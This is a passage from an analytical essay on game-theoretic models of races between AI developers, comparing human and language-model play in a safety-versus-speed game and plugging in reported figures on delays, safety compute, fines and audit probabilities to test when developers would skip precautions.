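The rules of the game make it hard to isolate the effect of falling behind. Each UNSAFE choice moves a player half a step further than a SAFE one, so a player's lead in steps is half the number of extra UNSAFE choices they have made. The player who is ahead has therefore played UNSAFE more often, perhaps out of habit or a liking for speed. Testing the effect of falling behind would require assigning leads at random, for instance by giving a randomly chosen player a head start.

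Fernández Domingos and Han also point out that every group faced the same competition. No group played alone, so the experiment cannot show how many people would have taken the same gamble without a rival. It also leaves out harm to others, since a setback affected only the player who had taken the risk.

### Experiments in which people can get caught

This race had no inspector, so it doesn't test the detection thresholds. A simple test would use the one-round game without accidents and vary the detection probability p. With the running example's payoffs, we would expect all players to choose UNSAFE at p = 0.3, a mixture at p = 0.5, and no players to choose UNSAFE at p = 0.7.

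*Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems* (Wu and Bayer, 2025) reports a similar experiment with both a rival and a risk of getting caught. The 248 participants played in teams of one contestant and one manager. In each of 20 rounds, two teams competed for shares of a 90-point prize. The contestant kept two thirds of the team's share and the manager got the rest. Each round, both teammates said whether they wanted to cheat, and a random draw decided whose choice counted. Cheating doubled the effectiveness of the contestant's effort. Audits caught cheats 25% of the time, and the fine was 55 or 65 points.

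| Who paid the fine | Fine | Contestants who chose to cheat (predicted) | Managers who chose to cheat (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| contestant only | 55 | 45% (0%) | 80% (100%) |
| contestant only | 65 | 42% (0%) | 80% (100%) |
| both | 55 | 62% (50%) | 62% (100%) |
| both | 65 | 50% (50%) | 56% (0%) |

People reacted to penalties, but much less strongly than the theory predicts. When contestants paid the whole fine, cheating lost them at least 13.75 points on average and could gain them at most 11.7, so they should never have cheated. They chose to in more than 40% of cases. Managers who paid nothing should always have cheated, but about a fifth of their choices were honest.

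A real inspectorate should probably expect similar behavior. Raising the detection probability just above a threshold may reduce UNSAFE development without ending it, and some developers may be careful even below the threshold. But Wu and Bayer kept the detection probability at 25% throughout, so their results don't show how people would respond to more frequent audits.

Unlike the two-player race, the experiment also used teams, and a company's decision to skip a test can likewise involve several people with different interests. Managers chose cheating less often when they had to pay part of the fine, but contestants cheated more because their own share was smaller. Overall, sharing the fine reduced cheating only when the fine was 65, from 61% to 53% of all choices. This difference was clearest in the second half of the experiment, but was only marginally significant even then.

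*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) studied a game between an inspector and one person who could break a rule, and found that fines were effective. The experiment covers only part of the safety-versus-speed problem, because that person had no competitor who could profit from speed.

An idea from sport fits the race for a large prize more closely. *Conditional pension funds to combat cheating in sporting contests* proposes that athletes pay part of their earnings into a fund and get the money back long after they retire, provided nobody has caught them doping. In laboratory contests, the fund compared favourably with fines and bans. In a doctoral thesis that includes this work, Wu (2019) explains that the fund, unlike a ban, still deters athletes who are about to retire, and also works when better tests reveal doping years later. An AI developer could similarly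 be required to leave part of its prize in a fund until outsiders have had time to examine how it won.

Inspections may also change who is tempted to cheat. *Cheating and enforcement in asymmetric rank-order tournaments*, a theoretical paper, finds that the leader has more incentive to cheat when audits are rare, while the player who is behind has more incentive when audits are frequent. The online race had no audits, but the leader had more to lose from a setback. So even if falling behind made those players less careful, it might not have the same effect on companies under inspection.

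People have also acted out AI races in much more detailed games. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game with cards and dice that a group of academics has been developing since 2019. According to Axios, six years of these simulations support the worry that runaway competition will lead to reckless adoption of unsafe technologies. Role-play can raise possibilities that a payoff matrix omits, but it cannot isolate the effect of a single variable, such as the probability of detection.

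### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues gave the rules of the online race to seven language models, and each model played against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's models chose UNSAFE 17% (GPT-5-nano) and 54% (GPT-5.4-nano) of the time, and Anthropic's chose it 22% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 33% (Claude Opus 5) of the time. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People chose UNSAFE 56% of the time.

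The models also reacted differently to the maximum risk. The table gives UNSAFE rates for people from the second round on and for five of the models over whole races, with 20 players per model at each risk level.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
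| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

GPT-5.4-nano looks much like the average person here, but people differed widely from one another. At every risk level, some almost never played UNSAFE and others nearly always did, while each model kept to a much narrower range. When Pham and colleagues checked the first five rounds of each game for eleven common patterns, they found all eleven among the people. Three of them accounted for 95% of GPT-5-nano's games, and Claude Opus 5 only ever produced two. About half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of the patterns.

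Some of this contrast is expected, because sixty games by one model are more like sixty games by one person than like single games by sixty people. The seven models together vary a good deal, and a larger collection might vary as much as the human sample.

People and some models also seemed to respond to different things. In a statistical model used to predict choices, the rival's last move had 48% of the total weight for people, more than any other factor. It had 51% for Claude Sonnet 5 but only 4% for GPT-5-nano, whose choices depended more on its position in the race. However, when a model plays against a copy of itself, it is hard to tell whether it is reacting to its rival or both copies are reacting to the same situation.

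### Can the models follow the game?

A model can give a valid answer in every round without keeping track of the race. Pham and colleagues checked for this with 685 test answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Chinese model.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Recall a rule | 97% |
| Look up the payoffs of one round | 100% |
| Work out the final result | 53% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37% |
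| Update the state after a round | 22% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 17% |

Qwen therefore got the rules right but mostly failed to apply them over several rounds. In a separate test, its play also changed with the story around the game and with the names of the choices. When the letters P and Q replaced SAFE and UNSAFE, the story affected how often Qwen played UNSAFE only if P stood for SAFE. Renaming the choices should make no difference to a player who understands the payoffs.

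Qwen2.5-7B's failures show that a low UNSAFE rate may have nothing to do with strategy. A model might choose SAFE simply because the word sounds like the right answer. The people in the online experiment saw the same words, so this could have influenced them too. Qwen2.5-7B was not one of the seven models in the main comparison and is much weaker than the best of them, so its failures don't show that a model like Claude Opus 5 cannot follow a nine-round game. The study does not report the same check for those seven models.

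Instructions also had a large effect on how the models played. Pham and colleagues told models how willing their company's executive was to take risks, on a six-level scale. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised the UNSAFE rate by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. By contrast, people's measured attitude to risk made almost no difference to how they played.

The choice of model can also reverse a result about regulation. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), two older models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, played a developer, a regulator and a user. Safe development cost the developer 0.5, while a strict regulator fined an unsafe developer 1.5. In some games, users could see whether the regulator was strict and decide whether to trust on that basis. In single-round games, this made users more trusting and developers more compliant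 when GPT-4o played the roles. With Mistral Large, users trusted nobody, developers broke the rules and regulators were lenient. The games had only one developer, so they did not test how inspections work in a race.

### Why UNSAFE play does not make a model unsafe

A low UNSAFE rate, such as GPT-5-nano's, which was the lowest of the seven models, doesn't show that a model is safe, because nobody gets hurt in this game and UNSAFE often earns more. At a maximum risk of 10%, two players who always play UNSAFE expect to earn 61.2 each, compared with 59 for two who always play SAFE. Claude Opus 5 chose UNSAFE almost every time at that level and almost never at 90%, where UNSAFE is a very bad bet. GPT-5-nano hardly changed its behaviour between the two levels. Claude seems to have grasped the rules better, but neither pattern shows whether the model would skip a safety test in real work that could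 harm someone.

To find that out, researchers would have to give a model an actual development task, with tests it could skip and a deadline that would be easier to meet by skipping them. They would also have to vary the instructions, since one sentence about an executive's attitude to risk can move a model from mostly SAFE to mostly UNSAFE play.

The models' choices are even weaker evidence about AI companies. A model in this game has no investors to satisfy and no product that could fail, and it plays whatever kind of executive the prompt describes. The people in the online race at least played for money, but the prize was £2, and they decided alone within two minutes. A company's managers have months to discuss a launch with their engineers and lawyers, and they may go to court if it goes wrong. This could make them more careful than the players, but they could also be less careful if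 they don't bear the consequences of their decisions, as with the managers in Wu and Bayer's experiment.

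## Putting real developers' numbers into the game

In the running example, a careful developer spends half of its revenue and a third of its time on safety. Figures that AI companies and outside observers published in 2025 and 2026 allow a rough check of these values. Many of them concern only Anthropic, so they may not hold for its rivals.

### How much time precautions take

An estimate of the speed advantage s has to start from reported delays, because nobody can observe the same company building the same model both with and without precautions. If careful development takes T months and skipping the precautions would save d months, then s = T/(T − d).

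According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said the delay probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A company that held back every model for four months of a twelve-month cycle would have an s of 12/8 = 1.5, the value in the running example.

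Other precautions take much less time. In 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times reported in April of that year that testers who once had several months were getting only days. If building and testing a model takes a year in total, three months of testing corresponds to an s of 1.33 and one week to about 1.02.

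These calculations assume that all other work stops during the precaution, but a developer can work on its next model while a finished one waits for release. The Mythos delay cost Anthropic sales but may hardly have slowed its research. The game uses the same s for a developer's share of sales and for its chance of finishing first, but a real developer may have a high s for sales and an s close to 1 for the final prize.

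### Why a six-week delay may cost only days

In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower AI development and described steps that Anthropic had taken by itself. One was to delay pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, for its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay lasts at least six weeks and is mainly meant to give Anthropic time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei considers the delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as he explains in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would be almost half of its lead.

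The AI Futures Project reached a very different figure. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that its modelling suggests the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

The difference arises because only one step has stopped, while Anthropic's researchers can still look for better training methods and its chips can do other work. The run that starts in January can use what the company has learned since November, so it should produce a better model than the run it replaces. A delay in one step delays the whole race only if all the other work has to wait for it.

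A single delay also sets a developer back by the same amount however long the race is, while the gap created by a speed advantage grows with the length of the race. At s = 1.5, a careful developer falls four months behind if the race takes it one year, and eight months behind if the race takes it two.

A waiting period that applies to every new model is closer to what s measures. As an experiment, when a model advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on further capabilities. Amodei suggests that a law could require 60 to 90 days. The next table converts Lifland's median estimates into values of s, assuming that a careful developer needs two years to reach each milestone.

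| Precaution | Delay to the milestone | Implied s |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week stop, if all work stopped | 6 weeks | 1.06 |
| Six-week pretraining delay, research continues | 2 to 3 days | 1.003 |
| 14-day waiting period, until AI fully automates AI research | about 2 weeks | 1.02 |
| 14-day waiting period, until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | 1.04 |
| 60–90-day waiting period, until AI fully automates AI research | about 2 months | 1.09 |
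| 60–90-day waiting period, until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | 1.17 to 1.26 |

Lifland stresses that the estimates for the longer waiting period are highly uncertain. They assume that the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027, but even so, none of the values reaches 1.5. A range of 1.01 to 1.3 seems more plausible for the race to a final prize. For sales, 1.5 is possible if a company often holds back finished models.

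Anthropic was building its systems about twice as quickly in autumn 2026 as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). This compares Anthropic's speed with its own past speed, not with the speed it would reach by cutting corners, so the factor of two is not an estimate of s. But it does mean that waiting now gives up more progress, since a six-week stop loses as much as a twelve-week stop did a year earlier.

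### What safety costs

The best available figure for the resources developers devote to safety is for compute, the computing power they use to train and run their models. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate comes from Anthropic's own publication, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

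The 6% share gives an upper limit for one part of c, the compute used for safety research. Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure was almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, according to You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Even if all of it had gone into research, 6% would be just under $600 million. A company whose compute bill is no higher than its revenue therefore spends at most 6% of revenue on compute for safety research. In the game, two careful developers each have revenue of b/2, so this part of c is at most 0.03b. In the running example, c is 0.25b.

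The full cost could be higher, since companies also pay safety researchers and run safeguards whenever customers use a model. Safeguards can also deter customers. Constantin reports Amodei saying that rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a selling point against it. But c should include only what a developer would save by playing UNSAFE, and a company that cut corners might well keep the safety research that makes its products more reliable.

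Whether a precaution takes money or time can depend on where the compute comes from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. A lab that gives customers less compute loses sales but reaches each capability on the same date, while giving researchers less also slows the lab down. In Gan's baseline, moving compute from customers to safety early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, within one point of the best rule tested that also cuts capability research. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions. In the game, a developer that cares mostly about the final prize could pay for a good deal of safety through c and keep s close to 1.

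### Who could catch a careless developer?

Outsiders can rarely tell from a finished product which tests its developer skipped. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have moved on to later training stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Employees see such decisions being made, and California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, protects some of those who report serious dangers. But employees who speak out risk their careers and their shares in the company.

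Outside evaluators can see almost as much if a company gives them access. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, so that the evaluators can verify safety practices and report incidents. Amodei writes that this work has begun.

Even when evaluators have access, the public may not learn what they find. The evaluation group METR studied how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable in a race, but the redactions make the evidence harder to check. A violation described only in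 a redacted paragraph doesn't count towards p, because customers never learn of it.

Auditors could also check how a company uses its compute. According to Wheatley (2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*), Anthropic describes compute as one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. Dean and Larsen (2026, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*) propose that companies log every computing job, publish a breakdown regularly, perhaps every two weeks, and have a third party verify it. They consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat.

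That would be accurate enough to check a large shift in resources, such as the drop in capability research from 66% to 20% of compute in Dean and Larsen's illustration of pacing. It may not be accurate enough to show whether a company still does its safety work, if that work takes only about 6% of research compute. Compute audits are therefore better suited to limiting speed than to finding skipped tests.

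Regulators mostly rely on what companies report. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers detecting critical safety incidents and reporting them externally, but a developer can skip tests for years without an incident. Anthropic's public risk reports still depend largely on self-reporting, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Such a body could understand the technology better than most regulators do, but it would be judging the companies that set it up.

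Nobody seems to have measured p for any of these groups. Counting known violations is not enough, because one would also need to know how many went unnoticed. Inspectors could estimate p by having a company secretly plant some violations and counting how many the auditors find. Until somebody does this, a detection probability of 5% a year is about as defensible as one of 50%.

### What the law takes from an offender

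Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. The maximum fine is 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million.

For a large company with a 10% chance of being caught, the expected fine is at most 0.1 × 3% = 0.3% of turnover. A developer that saved 3% of turnover by dropping its safety work would gain ten times that maximum expected fine. The fine would offset the gain only if detection were certain.

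American penalties are smaller. California's SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, so a company with a turnover of $10 billion would have to commit 300 violations to owe as much as the largest fine it could face in Europe. New York's RAISE Act, as the governor signed it in December 2025, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It is due to take effect in January 2027. Lotz notes that the federal government is still debating whether federal law should override state rules on AI.

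These state laws are mainly about transparency. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says they require companies to describe their safety practices publicly, and argues that transparency alone is no longer enough. California can also penalise a large developer for failing to follow its own published framework. This gives developers a motive to promise less in their frameworks, so that they are less likely to break them and be penalised.

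The AI Act also lets the Commission restrict a model's access to the European market or have the provider withdraw it. This resembles the game's penalty, in which an offender sells nothing for a round, but a global company would lose only its European sales. If c is 3% of the market and s is 1.1, a developer gains about 10% of its revenue by cutting corners against a careful rival.

| If inspectors catch the developer, it loses | SAFE is the best reply to SAFE above p = |
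|---|---|
| all revenue for the round | 0.10 |
| a fifth of its revenue for the round | 0.51 |
| a fine of 3% of its revenue | no value is high enough |

Exclusion from a large market is thus a serious threat even if detection is uncertain. But the Commission might not use this power against a product that many European businesses depend on, and developers will take that doubt into account.

### Promises that depend on rivals

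Some developers' safety policies depend on what rivals do, as the Conditionally Safe strategy does. OpenAI wrote in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The framework was still the foundation of OpenAI's approach in May 2026, according to OpenAI (2026).

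OpenAI's clause is much milder than the Conditionally Safe strategy. A Conditionally Safe developer responds to any UNSAFE move by dropping all precautions in the next round. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its precautions only partly, and only after a rival's release. Its promise to stay above the rival's level of precaution makes a chain reaction less likely, but the milder response also does less to deter the rival.

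Anthropic has moved away from promising to pause even if its competitors don't. In a passage of its policy quoted by PC Gamer, the company warns that if careful companies paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

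This reasoning is about the best reply to a careless rival, not about punishing it. Han and colleagues' Conditionally Safe developers also cut corners to avoid falling further behind, so their behaviour can look the same. But a company that explains its policy this way tells its rivals little about what they would gain by being careful. GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

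Threatening to copy a rival does not always deter it from cutting corners. In a long race with the running example's payoffs and no accidents or inspections, a rival that cuts corners earns 2.4 in the first round and 2 in each later one, compared with 1 per round for staying careful, so it earns more even after retaliation. If c is only 3% of the market, mutual SAFE earns 1.88 and mutual UNSAFE earns 2(1 − p_r), where p_r is the risk of a ruinous accident. Retaliation then begins to deter once p_r exceeds about 6%.

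Amodei expects rivals to copy good practices as well as bad ones. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. In the game, an advantage in recruitment would work like customers' willingness to pay more for careful work. Amodei's account is the only evidence for the size of this effect, and the effect is unlikely to extend to practices that cost a company months of sales.

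### Which results survive a change in the numbers?

The evidence allows a wide range of values. A low value for c/b is 0.01, and a very high one is 0.25, which the running example uses. The value of s ranges from 1.01 to 1.5. The table uses values for p of 5%, 20% and 50% per round. It assumes that there are no accidents and no final prize and, as in the original model, that customers leave an offender for its rival.

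| c/b | s | Gain from cutting corners, as a share of a careful developer's revenue | p = 0.05 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 2.5% | both SAFE | both SAFE | both SAFE |
| 0.03 | 1.1 | 11% | both UNSAFE | both SAFE | both SAFE |
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 22% | both UNSAFE | both SAFE | both SAFE |
| 0.10 | 1.2 | 29% | both UNSAFE | both UNSAFE | both SAFE |
| 0.25 | 1.1 | 55% | both UNSAFE | both UNSAFE | one of each |
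| 0.25 | 1.5 | 70% | both UNSAFE | both UNSAFE | one of each |

(The gain is for a developer that nobody catches and whose rival is careful.)

If nobody checks, UNSAFE is dominant in every row. In the top row, this would reverse if customers paid just over 2.5% more for tested products. In the bottom row, they would have to pay 70% more.

The detection probability that makes SAFE the best reply to SAFE varies far more. It is 58% in the running example, 10% with c/b = 0.03 and s = 1.1, and 2.5% in the top row. The chicken range shrinks from 15 percentage points in the bottom row to about two or less in the top three rows. If safety takes as few resources as the compute figures suggest, a small rise in detection could move both developers from UNSAFE to SAFE, with hardly any range in which only one tests.

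That assumes the penalty is a full round's revenue. If the only penalty were a fine of 3% of revenue, even certain detection would not deter a developer in five of the six rows, and deterrence in the top row would require a detection probability of 83%. The fine's weakness is therefore much less sensitive to the exact values of c and s than the detection threshold is.

With real developers' numbers, the claim that developers would oppose a safety rule no longer holds. Without inspections, both prefer mutual SAFE once the probability of a setback exceeds 6% if c/b is 0.03, or 2% if it is 0.01, compared with 50% in the running example. When safety costs this little, even a modest risk of a setback turns the deadlock into a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies would benefit from a rule that bound them both.

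A large final prize has much the same effect at any speed advantage. In a short race, the setback probability above which imitation favours SAFE is 0.78 at s = 1.5 and 0.67 at s = 1.01, because even a one-day lead wins the whole prize. If the leading companies are in fact months apart, though, the leader could take a precaution that delays it by two or three days and would probably still win.
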